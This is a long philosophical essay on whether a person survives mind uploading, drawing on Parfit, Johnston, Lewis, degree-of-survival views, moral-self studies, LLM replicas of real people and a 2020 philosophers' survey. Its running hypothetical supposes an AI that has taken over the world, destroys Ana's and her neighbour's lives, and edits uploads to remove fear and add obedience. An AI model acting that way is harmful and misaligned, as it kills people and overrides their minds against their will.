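Three centuries sounds like far too long to be away. But there is a simple argument that the length of the gap makes no difference:

1. Ana can survive a gap of one second.
2. If she can survive a gap of some length, she can survive a gap one second longer.
3. Therefore she can survive a gap of 300 years, which is about 9.5 billion seconds.

This argument has the same form as the unreliable one about heaps of sand, but here the second premise has independent support. Removing a grain makes a heap smaller, but another second in storage doesn't change a properly maintained file, so the upload wakes with the same memories after 9.5 billion seconds as after one.

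Animals that survive being frozen suggest the same thing. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How to put life on hold… or die temporarily*, scientists have revived microscopic animals called rotifers after about 24,000 years in the Arctic, and tiny worms from permafrost 30,000 to 40,000 years old. It is hard to tell whether their metabolism had stopped entirely. Still, it would be odd to say that a long wait had turned a worm into a different worm, because the worm's state is what matters. Nautilus reports that some dried worms are fragile enough to crumble into powder, but will squirm again in water if they are still intact.

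The first premise is less secure. In a one-second version of Case A, the scanner destroys Ana's brain and a computer starts the emulation a second later. The premise seems obvious if we instead imagine her brain pausing for a second and starting again. Anyone who thinks uploading kills people will say she was already dead when the second began, so a 300-year gap makes no difference to whether she survives. Someone who thinks she survives the one-second version has no good reason to change their mind about the long one. On both views, what Chalmers calls delayed uploading is no more dangerous than instant uploading, provided that the file stays intact and nobody runs a rival emulation.

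Brown's version of the closest-continuer theory is an exception, because it counts closeness in time as one of the connections between a person and her successor. After a long enough wait, the upload might be too distant in time to be Ana. But this would require a time limit, sharp or vague, like the limits on distance and speed that Wiley and Koene reject. Nothing in the file would change when the limit passed.

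The 300 years would matter a great deal to Ana in other ways. Her sister is long dead, her job and her street may have disappeared, and perhaps nobody speaks her language. Whether she has lost all this is a separate question from whether she has survived, though such losses can make it feel as if she hasn't. Suppose the AI had cooled Ana's whole body without damaging it, kept it for 300 years and then warmed it up. Almost everyone would agree that the woman who woke was Ana, and she would have lost just as much. Now suppose instead that the AI destroyed her brain, started the emulation a second later and sent it home in a robotic body to her flat and her sister. The upload would have lost very little, but an animalist would say that Ana was dead.

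How much Ana loses depends on who else is run, as well as on the date. If the archive also holds her sister's file, and somebody runs both on the same morning, the upload may have someone to talk to who remembers the same childhood. If the AI runs only Ana's file, she will be just as alone after one year as after 300.

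## Partial, compressed and edited simulations

Ana's file would be unharmed by three hundred years in storage if nobody altered it, but an AI might not keep it whole. By the earlier storage estimates, eight billion scans would fill about 125 million zettabytes even after compression. An AI that cared only slightly about people could save most of that space by discarding detail, and it could rewrite the rest. Case D covers the results.

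### Four kinds of loss

The simulation may be incomplete. For example, the AI may have deleted Ana's memories from before she was ten, or the brain regions that handle vision. Nobody knows how much of a brain can be lost before the person no longer survives. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival what would convince them that a brain still held the information critical to identity. Seventeen of 21 would accept evidence that the connections between neurons were traceable, while four would accept no indirect measurement. Brains seem to have some spare capacity. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues cite, researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons' response to the orientation of what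 the animal saw hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that a childhood memory would survive similar damage.

A lower-resolution simulation predicts what a person would do without copying the neural causes. Suppose Ana would refuse an order because she remembers being humiliated in her first job. An emulation would refuse for the same reason, but a coarser model may refuse because it contains a rule that Ana refuses nine orders in ten. The coarser model would reproduce her refusal but perhaps not the memory or resentment behind it, so the refusal may not count as a psychological link to Ana. The fading-experience argument also doesn't show that such a model would be conscious, because it is about systems that copy the brain's organisation.

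The AI may also edit the file deliberately, for instance by removing Ana's fear and adding obedience. On the narrow version of the psychological criterion, Parfit allows a person's character to change radically through her own efforts, ageing or experience, but not through unwanted tampering with her brain. On the wide version, the question is how much the AI left alone. The fear it removed is a lost link, and the obedience it added isn't a link to Ana, because she never had it. (Whether such an edit is an injury that should count as death is a separate question.)

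If there is no scan, the AI may reconstruct Ana from writings, videos and other people's recollections. Its apparent memories would resemble that of Parfit's climber, who seemed to remember a shout only because his companion had described it. A letter Ana wrote about a holiday is a fairly reliable cause of an apparent memory of that holiday, so the wide version might count that memory as a link. But a guess about her tenth birthday, however accurate, isn't a link even on the widest version if nothing about the birthday helped to produce it.

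### Counting the links

Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness, which is half the usual number of direct links over a day, gives a rough way to score these losses. Suppose again that 1,000 links are normal, so that 500 are enough. One upload keeps 90% of Ana's links and another keeps 40%. In a further case, the AI runs a complete upload for a day, edits out a tenth of its remaining links to Ana, runs it for another day, and continues until it has made ten edits. Leaving aside anything the upload forgets by itself, the scores are:

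| Upload | Links to Ana at the scan | Strongly connected to her? | Continuous with her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 90% | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps 40% | 400 | No | No |
| Loses 10% at each of ten edits | 349 | No | Yes |

The upload edited ten times has 1,000 × 0.9^10, or about 349, links left. It fell below the threshold at the seventh edit. But each version kept 90% of the previous version's links to Ana, and more than half of its own links to the previous version, so a chain of strong connections still leads back to Ana. On the wide version, this upload is Ana if there are no rivals, while the upload that keeps 400 links is not.

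The result also depends on whether anyone ran the intermediate versions. If the AI made all ten edits to the stored file and ran only the final version, the upload would have the same 349 links, but no intermediate people would have existed to form a chain.

Someone who thinks continuity is enough can point out that ordinary life changes people just as much. On the same figures, Ana at the scan had 349 links to herself at thirty. But the AI can go on editing, and after 44 edits fewer than ten of the original 1,000 links remain, with the chain still unbroken. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, both in theory and in practice, although connectedness can't itself be the criterion of identity.

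The threshold also seems too exact. An upload with 500 links passes and one with 499 fails, even if they differ only by the memory of a bus journey. Parfit didn't think anyone could say precisely how many links are enough, and he used a longer series of cases to argue that sometimes there is no answer.

### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit imagines that scientists recorded every cell of the film star Greta Garbo when she was thirty, and that surgeons could use the record to operate on him. In the first of a range of cases, the surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with cells more like hers, and he wakes with a few apparent memories of her life, a new enjoyment of acting and slightly different eyes. Each later case replaces more cells and changes more of his psychology. Near the end of the range, the person who wakes has only a few of Parfit's cells, memories and habits.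 In the last case, the scientists destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

The range varies body and mind together to close off two replies. If surgeons changed only the patient's psychology, until he was just like Napoleon, he could say that he survived throughout because his brain did. If they replaced his cells with exact duplicates, he could say that he survived throughout because his psychology did. He can't say either about the replica of Garbo, which has no connection with him of any kind. The argument then runs:

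1. The patient survives if the surgeons do nothing, and doesn't survive if they replace him with a replica of Garbo.
2. If the question whether he survives always has a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the range a few more cells and one more psychological change make the difference between survival and death.
3. Changes as small as these can't make that difference.
4. Therefore, in some cases, the question has no yes-or-no answer.

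Parfit calls the question "empty" in those cases. He compares it to asking whether a club that stopped meeting is the same club as one its members started years later with the same name and rules. If the original club had no rule about reconvening, there may be no answer. The facts about the meetings and the rules are all the facts there are, so nobody is missing any information. Likewise, a patient in the middle of the range who knew which cells and memories he would keep would know everything about what was going to happen.

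The alternative is a sharp boundary that nobody could ever find, even by carrying out the operations. At some point in the range, a patient would first deny being Parfit, but his opinion would be no better evidence than an upload's. People still find the boundary tempting because, as Parfit observes in *The unimportance of identity*, it is natural to think that tomorrow's pain can't be partly mine. A soul could provide a boundary, but Parfit argues that if a soul carried our psychology, replacing a few cells would at some point erase all the patient's memories and character at once, whereas the evidence suggests that people can lose these gradually.

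Someone who doesn't believe in souls might say that every vague word has a hidden boundary, so that one particular grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. This is consistent, but it would make the boundary between life and death depend on how people happen to use a word, and the patient could reasonably ask why he should care about that. Parfit's own conclusion leaves some difficulty about boundaries, since the answer must still change from "yes" to "no answer" somewhere. He can reply that this boundary is vague too.

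The AI could do something similar with files by overwriting Ana's data with Bea's a little at a time. It wouldn't need to vary the body, because Ana's brain is already gone and nobody could cite it as proof that she survived throughout. On the wide version, the upload at one end of the range is Ana, the one at the other end is a copy of Bea, and some in between have no definite identity.

### Survival by degrees

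In *Surviving, to Some Degree*, the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller argue that a later person can be the same person as an earlier one to any degree from 0 to 1. They think intermediate cases therefore have answers, in the form of numbers. On the model they prefer, being the same person is a relation between stages of a life and not numerical identity, so it is survival in a looser sense.

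They imagine a miner called Freddie, whose employer backs him up and will build a replacement from the latest backup if he dies. He can go mining or go for coffee. Mining gives him or his replacement 100 units of well-being but has a 0.8 chance of killing him, while coffee is worth 50. Soon after a backup, he regards the replacement as 0.9 him. Mining is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 92, so he goes mining. Nine months later, he regards the replacement as only 0.25 him. Mining is now worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, so he goes for coffee. The two options are equally good when he regards the replacement as 0.375 him.

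Braddon-Mitchell and Miller claim only that Freddie's choices make sense, not that everyone would choose as he does. They also argue from simplicity. Memory and similarity come in degrees, so if survival is all or nothing, some additional fact has to fix the cut-off. They would do without that fact and let people's patterns of concern help to settle who counts as the same person.

Freddie's choices have other explanations. He might think the replacement would be wholly him but want compensation for the lost memories. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest a test in which he divides benefits between two possible replacements, one made from an old backup and one from a newer backup. If compensation were the explanation, the older one should get more, but they predict that many people would favour the newer. They report no results. Freddie might also be unsure whether the replacement would be him,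 and treat 0.25 as a probability. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller concede that this explains his choices equally well for anyone who already thinks survival is all or nothing.

Very small degrees cause more trouble. If a future being is one-billionth Annie and would be enormously happy, the arithmetic could imply that Annie should kill herself to bring it into existence. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller answer that human beings can enjoy only so much, and that a degree too small to detect counts as zero for her. This avoids the absurd result but brings back the kind of threshold they wanted to do without. They also hold that the degrees of several simultaneous successors can't add up to more than 1. In Case C, each upload would therefore be at most half Ana, and running a third copy would reduce the Oslo upload's share without anyone touching the machine in Oslo.

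The view ranks Ana's uploads sensibly. If the degree of survival follows the number of links, they are Ana to degrees of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.35, and the upload edited ten times no longer ranks above one that keeps more of her. But the view also allows greater well-being to compensate for Ana's disappearance. If an edit halved the degree to which the upload was Ana and more than doubled its well-being, Freddie's method would favour the edit. Skowron, Kąkol and Król (2023), in *The topology of persons, and surviving to some degree*, reply that although a person's characteristics come in degrees, being the same person doesn't. Ana can become half as stubborn without becoming half Ana, but this doesn't settle what happens when nearly all her characteristics have gone.

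### Memory and moral character

Counting psychological links gives a memory of a bus journey the same weight as a conscience, which most people don't do. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 if Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he lost either his desires or the memories of his life, and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience, the only change that took the average past the neutral point.

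In another of their studies, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait, from 0% for "the same person as before" to 100% for "completely different now". Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality 51.8%, desires 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%. Scores for memories varied a great deal, with 53.4% for losing cherished memories of time with parents and 21.7% for forgetting the commute to work. Moral traits also mattered most when participants imagined a soul moving to a new body, a reincarnation, and a friend they hadn't seen for forty years.

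Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real changes by surveying 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with frontotemporal dementia (which often damages moral behaviour), Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement). They rated whether the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. In a statistical model that included several symptoms, moral change was by far the best predictor of a perceived change of identity, and amnesia had no measurable effect. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of follow-up work, reports that changes for the better also disrupt perceived identity, and that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight.

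On these judgements, an AI that removed Ana's fear of disobeying and her willingness to stand up for other people would change her more than one that deleted her memories of years of commuting, even if the deletion destroyed far more links. But the studies are weak evidence about numerical identity, since a woman who says her husband seems like a stranger is still talking about her husband. Moral character is also a poor way to tell people apart, because millions of people are honest and kind, while only Ana has memories that come from her tenth birthday. Her character might matter more to her family than those memories and still be weaker evidence that an upload is Ana rather than some other decent person.

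### Replicas of real people

Crude versions of low-resolution reconstructions already exist. Researchers give a language model a description of a real person and test whether it can predict that person's answers to new questions. In the best-known study, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that the resulting replicas matched people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This score adjusts for people's inconsistency, so if a woman repeated 80% of her answers, a replica that matched 68% of them would score 85%.

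An 85% score does not mean that the replica has 85% of the person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that interviews alone gave a score of 0.83 in Park's study, but a model given only people's demographic details scored 0.74. Ahn and colleagues compared replicas in four public datasets with a much simpler method that predicted the average answer to each question for everyone. The simple method was more accurate in all four, although it used no information about the individual.

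They then measured how far each person's answers departed from the average. The replicas explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of this variation. People's inconsistency was only part of the reason, since 61% of the variation was stable when the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart. Most of the stable part was reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but disliking coriander. The replicas recovered about a tenth of this, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers. Longer descriptions helped only a little, and two models did worse after researchers trained them further on human answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly found that people's answers correlated with their replicas' about as strongly as height does with intelligence.

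Stronger models may do much better, and an AI that had taken over the world would have more information to use than a two-hour interview. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a more demanding test for replicas over long periods. Because Ana could respond to tomorrow in many ways, a good replica should match the whole range of her possible responses and how likely each one is. A replica that failed this test would clearly have lost something of hers.

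Passing the questionnaire would be much weaker evidence that Ana had survived. Ana's sister might learn to predict her well enough to answer any questionnaire on her behalf, but Ana still wouldn't survive in her sister. The sister has beliefs about Ana's memories and intentions, but not the memories and intentions themselves. A model that predicts Ana's answers could be in the same position, or could have no beliefs at all. An emulation and a good enough predictor would give the same answers, so someone would have to examine how the model produces them to tell which it is.

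## The claim that identity is not what matters

Suppose the machine in Oslo runs a faithful emulation of Ana, and the upload is conscious. Everyone knows what happened to her brain, how the file became a running program and which of her memories the upload has, yet they still disagree about whether she is alive. Parfit thought that they would disagree only about how to describe what they already knew, and that Ana would have no good reason to care who was right.

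### Reductionism and the further fact

Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He thought that a person's continued existence just consists in facts about her brain, body and mental life, and that someone could describe all these facts without assuming that they belong to one person. He compared this to learning that several trees growing together on a hill are a copse. Someone who already knew about the trees learns something about the word "copse" but nothing new about the hill.

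If this is right, questions about identity can be empty, as they were in the middle of the Combined Spectrum. Parfit thinks the question of whether the French Socialist Party survived its split in 1881 could also be empty. The fission of a person differs slightly, because he thinks the best description is that neither successor is the original person. But choosing this description doesn't add anything to the facts.

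The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds the further-fact view, which Parfit denies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swinburne thinks each of us is a compound of an immaterial soul and a living body. On this view, a soul can't divide or be half present, so there is always a definite answer to whether some future person is Ana. She may wake up in Oslo after 300 years, or the upload may be a stranger who has her memories. In Case C, she may be in Oslo, in Lima or in neither.

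If identity depends on a soul, no evidence could show whether the upload is Ana, because the file, the program and the upload's testimony would be the same either way. Some writers hope that a superintelligent AI could work out which procedures preserve identity. Weir (2024) replies in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that more computing power wouldn't help, because on this view the physical and psychological facts don't determine who anyone is. The AI would need data about where souls go. Ana's soul might move to the computer when her brain is destroyed, but Weir sees no reason to think it would.

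Parfit thought that souls might have existed but that we have no good evidence for them. He borrowed an argument from Locke and Kant that memories could pass from one soul to the next. If Ana got a new soul every night, each one would wake up certain that it had gone to bed the evening before. Her memory of yesterday is therefore no evidence that she has had the same soul since then.

People who believe in the further fact can still appeal to the conviction that tomorrow's pain either will or won't be theirs. Parfit felt this conviction too, and expected he always would. He compared it to feeling afraid when looking down from a skyscraper window while knowing he was safe.

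### From fission to what matters

Parfit's best-known argument about what matters compares the double transplant he called My Division with a single transplant, in which surgeons move one half of his brain into a new body and destroy the other half.

1. In the single transplant, Parfit's relation to the man who wakes up contains what matters in survival.
2. In the double transplant, his relation to each man is as good as his relation to the one man in the single transplant.
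3. So in the double transplant, his relation to each man contains what matters.
4. But in the double transplant, neither man is Parfit.
5. Therefore identity is not what matters in survival.

Anthony Brueckner objected that a version of this argument that Lewis had attributed to Parfit assumes that psychological continuity is what matters. Parfit (1993) replied that he had not assumed this and needed only the claim that the relation that matters, unlike identity, could hold between one person and two others.

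Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Parfit defends it by separating identity into two parts. One is relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. The other is uniqueness, which means that R holds to only one future person. Uniqueness depends on what happens in another operating theatre, and Parfit thinks R itself must be what matters most.

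*The unimportance of identity* illustrates this claim with a community in which every couple has exactly two children, always twins, and a child who loses its sibling suffers psychological damage. The parents naturally think it matters that each child has a twin. Then some couples have triplets. Strictly speaking, none of these children has a twin, but they all have siblings. The parents should have wanted each child to have at least one sibling.

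Parfit allows that uniqueness might matter a little. If he divided, both of his successors would want to write the same book, and the woman he loved couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But if he had always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, one successor could take up each career. None of these effects makes division nearly as bad as death.

Others think uniqueness matters much more. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, uses "Parfitian singularists" for people who agree that identity isn't what matters but hold that only a single successor can preserve what does. One reason is that people find it almost impossible to imagine themselves in two futures at once. Another is that two successors would have to share one person's property and obligations. These reasons have little force in Case C. The uploads may never meet, Ana's property disappeared centuries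 ago, and the Oslo upload's life would be no better if the Lima machine had stayed off.

Savage also argues that psychological continuity leaves out a person's relation to the world. Someone who enters a machine that feeds her pleasant illusions forever keeps her memories and character, but many people would consider this similar to death. If they are right, an upload in a virtual world might lack what matters even when there is no competing candidate for being the same person. But people can dread the machine simply because they expect to be inside it, as they would dread life imprisonment.

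### Any cause

The argument from fission doesn't show that a file is good enough, because each man in the double transplant has half of a living brain. But Parfit also claims that R matters whatever causes it. A treatment that usually fails but occasionally cures a disease completely leaves the people it cures as healthy as a reliable one would. Parfit thinks that R, too, is just as good when its cause is unusual or unreliable. He compares wanting to keep the same brain to wanting to keep one's own wedding ring instead of an exact duplicate, a wish he finds understandable but thinks shouldn't count for much.

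Another of Parfit's examples bears directly on the dispute about gradual replacement. All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They can do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting the new cells. Or they can remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones. If survival requires the same brain, the patient survives the first procedure and not the second. Parfit asks how the order of removal and insertion could matter so much. Weber could answer that the order determines whether the old brain helps to sustain the new parts. This is a real difference, but Weber would still need an argument for why the patient should care about it.

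Otsuka (2016) distinguishes identity from what matters but doesn't think the distinction helps people who are copied. He argues that you become someone who results from your fission, even though the two of you aren't identical, so you have good reason to anticipate that person's experiences. He thinks a replica merely replaces you. Someone who agrees could accept the whole argument from fission and still think Ana has nothing to look forward to.

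On Parfit's view, if the upload in Case A is conscious, Ana's relation to it contains what fundamentally matters, and it is unimportant whether anyone calls the upload Ana.

Parfit's discussion of a memory-erasing sleeping pill suggests what he would say about Case B. He had taken such pills himself, and once found under his razor a letter he couldn't remember writing, in which he had told himself what he had decided. Ana could leave the upload a similar letter during her last week. Parfit would say that her relation to the upload still contains almost everything that matters, though he admits that his view is especially hard to believe when the original person is still alive and about to die.

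In Case C, the second upload takes little away from Ana and might even benefit her. Parfit argues that a person can rationally care less about a future self with whom she has fewer psychological connections, so in Case D Ana has less reason to care about an upload that keeps 400 of her 1,000 links than about one that keeps 900.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary ageing. Ana at fifty would have had 349 links to herself at forty if the AI had left her alone, on the invented figures used earlier. An unedited upload has about 1,000 when it wakes. If her concern should follow connectedness alone, she should care more about the upload's first morning, three centuries away, than about her own fiftieth birthday. Parfit thinks continuity matters as well, which softens this result, but he doesn't think distance in time matters in itself.

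### Johnston's two objections

Parfit also has an argument that doesn't depend on fission:

1. A person's identity over time is made up entirely of other facts, such as facts about her brain and memories.
2. When a fact is made up entirely of others, nothing but those others can matter in itself.
3. Therefore personal identity doesn't matter in itself.

The philosopher Mark Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and thinks it runs in the wrong direction. He argues that the facts about brains and memories may be unimportant in themselves but still matter because they add up to somebody's survival.

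Parfit answers with the example of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. He thinks that if the heartbeat is worth nothing in itself, it would be strange to keep it going just so that we can call the patient alive. He says this would be "treating language as more important than reality".

Johnston also objects that the argument would show that nothing matters, since if physicalism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit replies that he uses "consists in" for a much closer relation. Someone who understood the word "person" and knew all about a person's physical and psychological continuity could work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out all the important facts about a person from a knowledge of English and the movements of particles. This answers Johnston if identity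 is a matter of description once we know the other facts, which Swinburne would deny.

Ernest Sosa defends reasoning like Johnston's with an example that Weir discusses. Someone loves cubes but has never cared about solids with six square faces. When he learns that this is what cubes are, he should start caring about such solids, not stop loving cubes. Weir replies with the example of someone who values amethyst because he thinks it prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably lose interest. The amethyst is the better comparison if people value survival because they believe in a further fact. Parfit thinks most people believe in one, often without realising it, but someone who never did is more like the lover of cubes.

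Johnston's other objection is that a rare case shouldn't overturn a concern that works well in ordinary life. *Johnston on Fission* (Garrett 2004) quotes his view that caring about both successors would be "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case". When people care about their future, they ordinarily assume that exactly one person will continue their life. When this assumption fails, they may extend their concern to the successors without concluding that identity never mattered. Johnston even concedes that he wouldn't sacrifice much to ensure that only one half of his brain survived, although he thinks he would definitely survive only in that case.

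Garrett replies that Johnston hasn't shown that special concern requires a single successor, since having only one may just be what has always happened. This objection is fair, though Johnston could ask Parfit for an argument that ordinary concern never depended on there being only one.

Even if Johnston is right about ordinary life, Ana's situation isn't ordinary, and Weir makes the same point about anyone who hopes to upload. Johnston's concession may still not give Ana all she needs, because in the passages Garrett quotes, Johnston extends his concern through a "neurally-based" relation. This relation covers people who each receive half a brain, but it doesn't obviously cover a computer running a file.

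### Lewis's attempt to keep both

Lewis thought that psychological continuity and identity are both what matters. If two people shared Parfit's body before the operation, both survive it, and there seems to be no case of continuity without identity.

Parfit questioned whether identity and psychological continuity coincide, and a version of Case C shows the difficulty. Suppose somebody deletes the Lima upload after one day, while the Oslo upload runs for forty years. On Lewis's view, two people were in the scanner, and one of them stopped existing after a day in Lima. Yet both shared the thoughts of the woman in the scanner, and someone in Oslo is psychologically continuous with her for forty years. The person who ended in Lima therefore had forty years of what matters if continuity is what matters, but only one day if identity is.

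As Weir reports, Lewis conceded that in such cases a person can rationally want only that somebody will be continuous with her, not that she herself will be that somebody. While she is in the scanner, any wish to wake up in Oslo belongs equally to the person who will wake up in Lima. So identity and what matters can differ on Lewis's view too.

### What an animalist can accept

An animalist can say that Ana died in the scanner and still agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters. To persuade people who hold bodily views, Parfit imagines being partly paralysed while his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons can graft Parfit's head onto his twin's healthy body. If a person goes where most of the body goes, the man who wakes up will be the twin, with Parfit's memories and a false belief about who he is. Parfit thinks he should have the operation anyway. An animalist who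 agrees has accepted that identity isn't always what matters, but she can still think that a file would be no substitute, because in Parfit's case the living brain survives.

Thomas Nagel thinks that each of us essentially is a brain, and that what matters is that this brain continues. Parfit replies that even if Nagel is right about persons, we could start using "I" for "series-persons", who pass from brain to brain as long as R holds. He names his own series-person Phoenix Parfit. Someone could likewise say that a series-Ana survives in Case A even though Ana doesn't. But Olson's imaginary object that consists of Ana until midnight and you afterwards is just as easy to name, and its future gives Ana no comfort. The series-person's future would matter to her only if R matters, which Parfit has to establish separately.

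### Whether ordinary survival matters less

Critics say that Parfit makes uploading look as good as survival only by making survival look worse, and he agrees. Someone who fears the Teletransporter wants the person on Mars to be him in some especially deep way, but Parfit thinks nobody is related to his future self in that way, even if he never uses the machine. He writes that "ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica".

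How bad this is depends on how much R matters. Swinburne thinks that if identity were only physical and psychological continuity, it would have no value, and people should be indifferent to whether they live or die. John Perry, himself a reductionist, holds a similar view. He thinks Ana has a reason to prevent anyone's pain, but no extra reason to prevent her own unless it would interfere with her projects. Parfit distinguishes the Extreme Claim, that reductionism leaves us with no reason for special concern about our own futures, from the Moderate Claim, that R gives us such a reason.

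Parfit admits that he knows no argument that refutes either claim. He considers the fact that parents have reasons for special concern about their children, even though parent and child aren't identical. But he decides that this doesn't help, partly because a mother who is distressed by her child's future pain doesn't expect to feel it. The fact that we all go on caring about our own futures doesn't help either, because evolution would have produced this concern whether or not it was justified.

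If his arguments work, they therefore show that being uploaded is about as good for Ana as living until tomorrow would have been, but they don't show how good that is.

### A dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from ageing, death and other human limits, and many see uploading as one way to achieve this. Weir uses Parfit's work to argue that the usual case for uploading contradicts itself.

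1. The usual reason for wanting to upload is that you yourself will escape death and enjoy a much better life, which matters greatly only if the further-fact view is true.
2. The usual reason for believing that you will survive uploading is that you are a pattern of psychological or physical continuity, which requires reductionism.
3. The further-fact view and reductionism can't both be true.
4. Therefore the usual case for uploading is incoherent.

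The appeal to self-interest is often explicit. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a blissful posthuman addresses the reader and signs off as "Your Possible Future Self". *The Transhumanist FAQ* reassures people that, on a widely accepted view, they survive as long as patterns such as their memories and values do.

A transhumanist could adopt the further-fact view and use Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement to argue that people would survive. Weir thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's silicon circuits do the work of neurons, but Weir says this difference matters only if preserving a brain's function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers wanted to prove.

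A transhumanist could instead stop promising survival and value psychological continuity for its own sake. Weir finds it unsettling to think of leaving behind digital replicas who aren't him. He adds that people who value continuity should prefer modest improvements, because turning into a superintelligence would break most of their psychological connections to their present selves.

The first premise is too strong. On the Moderate Claim, a reductionist can want to upload for the same reason she wants to wake up tomorrow. But she has to give up the idea that death destroys something deeper than these connections, and Weir is right that much transhumanist writing relies on that idea.

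### With and without a scan

Ana didn't choose to be uploaded, but people can be inconsistent about her in the same way. Suppose the AI also kills her neighbour Carl and doesn't scan him. Someone optimistic about uploading might say that Carl has lost everything and that Ana, once the upload is running, has lost only her old surroundings.

Parfit's claim narrows the difference between Ana's case and Carl's. It makes what happened to Ana less like death, because somebody will remember her childhood and act on her intentions, but it also makes Carl's death less of a loss than it seemed. Parfit describes his own death as the fact that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones. Described this way, he says, "my death seems to disappear". He found this consoling and reported that he had become less concerned about the rest of his own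 life and more concerned about other people's.

Carl has lost decades that he would have enjoyed, and Parfit's redescription doesn't make them less worth living. On the Moderate Claim, Ana also has something valuable that Carl lacks. On the Extreme Claim, neither had any special reason to care about their own future, so Ana had no such reason to prefer being scanned. Either way, an optimist can't use Parfit's view to show that the scan saved Ana and then measure the benefit by how terrible death seemed before accepting that view.

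In Case E, Ana has no advantage over Carl, even on the Moderate Claim. Nobody runs her file, so no later experience is connected to hers in the ways Parfit thought mattered.

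## What philosophers, practitioners and the public answer

Parfit thought most people believe in a further fact about identity, often without realising it. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran a large survey of philosophers in 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 14.9% of those who answered the question on personal identity accepted or leaned towards the further-fact view, compared with 43.7% for a psychological view and 19.1% for a biological view. No view had a majority. Parfit could still be right, because a questionnaire can't detect beliefs that people don't know they have.

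### Philosophers on teletransporters and uploading

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the wording, including "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" and "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or say something else, such as that they were undecided or that there was no fact of the matter.

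| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 1,016 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few people gave more than one answer.)

Everyone got the teletransporter question, but the uploading question was compulsory for only about 300 people. The rest chose to answer it, which doesn't seem to have filled the sample with enthusiasts. Including people who skipped the question, 24.7% of the compulsory group said "survival", compared with 25.0% of everyone who saw it.

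Philosophers who think people survive teletransportation also tend to think they survive uploading. The correlation between the two "survival" answers was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was among the strongest in the survey. But 35.2% chose "survival" for teletransportation and 27.5% for uploading. If the people who answered each question had similar views, at least a fifth of those who think we survive teletransportation don't think we survive uploading. The true share could be much larger, and the totals don't show how many of these people think uploading is death and how many are unsure.

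Doubts about conscious computers would explain the gap, since the traveller on Mars has a living brain and the upload doesn't. Other answers in the survey fit this explanation. Only 33% of philosophers favoured functionalism about consciousness, and 67% said there was no understanding in Searle's Chinese room, which is like his water-pipe example except that the man follows written rules. Philosophers who were more inclined to believe in conscious AI were also more likely to call uploading survival, with a correlation of 0.36.

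The psychological view had the same modest correlation of 0.36 with the belief that people survive uploading. Since 43.7% hold a psychological view and only 27.5% think uploading is survival, more than a third of the view's supporters must either deny that uploading is survival or be unsure, again assuming that the two groups are comparable. This is consistent, because someone who holds the narrow version of the psychological criterion thinks Ana needs her brain, and someone who holds the wide version may doubt that the upload has a mind. So it would be a mistake to cite the popularity of psychological theories as support for the belief that people survive uploading.

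Philosophers of mind answer much like philosophers overall. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that among 91 philosophers of mind at leading departments, 34% chose survival and 52% death. For all philosophers at those departments, the figures were 28% and 54%. Decision theorists answered very differently, with 42% choosing survival and 8% death, but there were only twelve of them, so 8% is one person. The post praises their answers on the grounds that the question is partly about terminology and "death" is a misleading answer.

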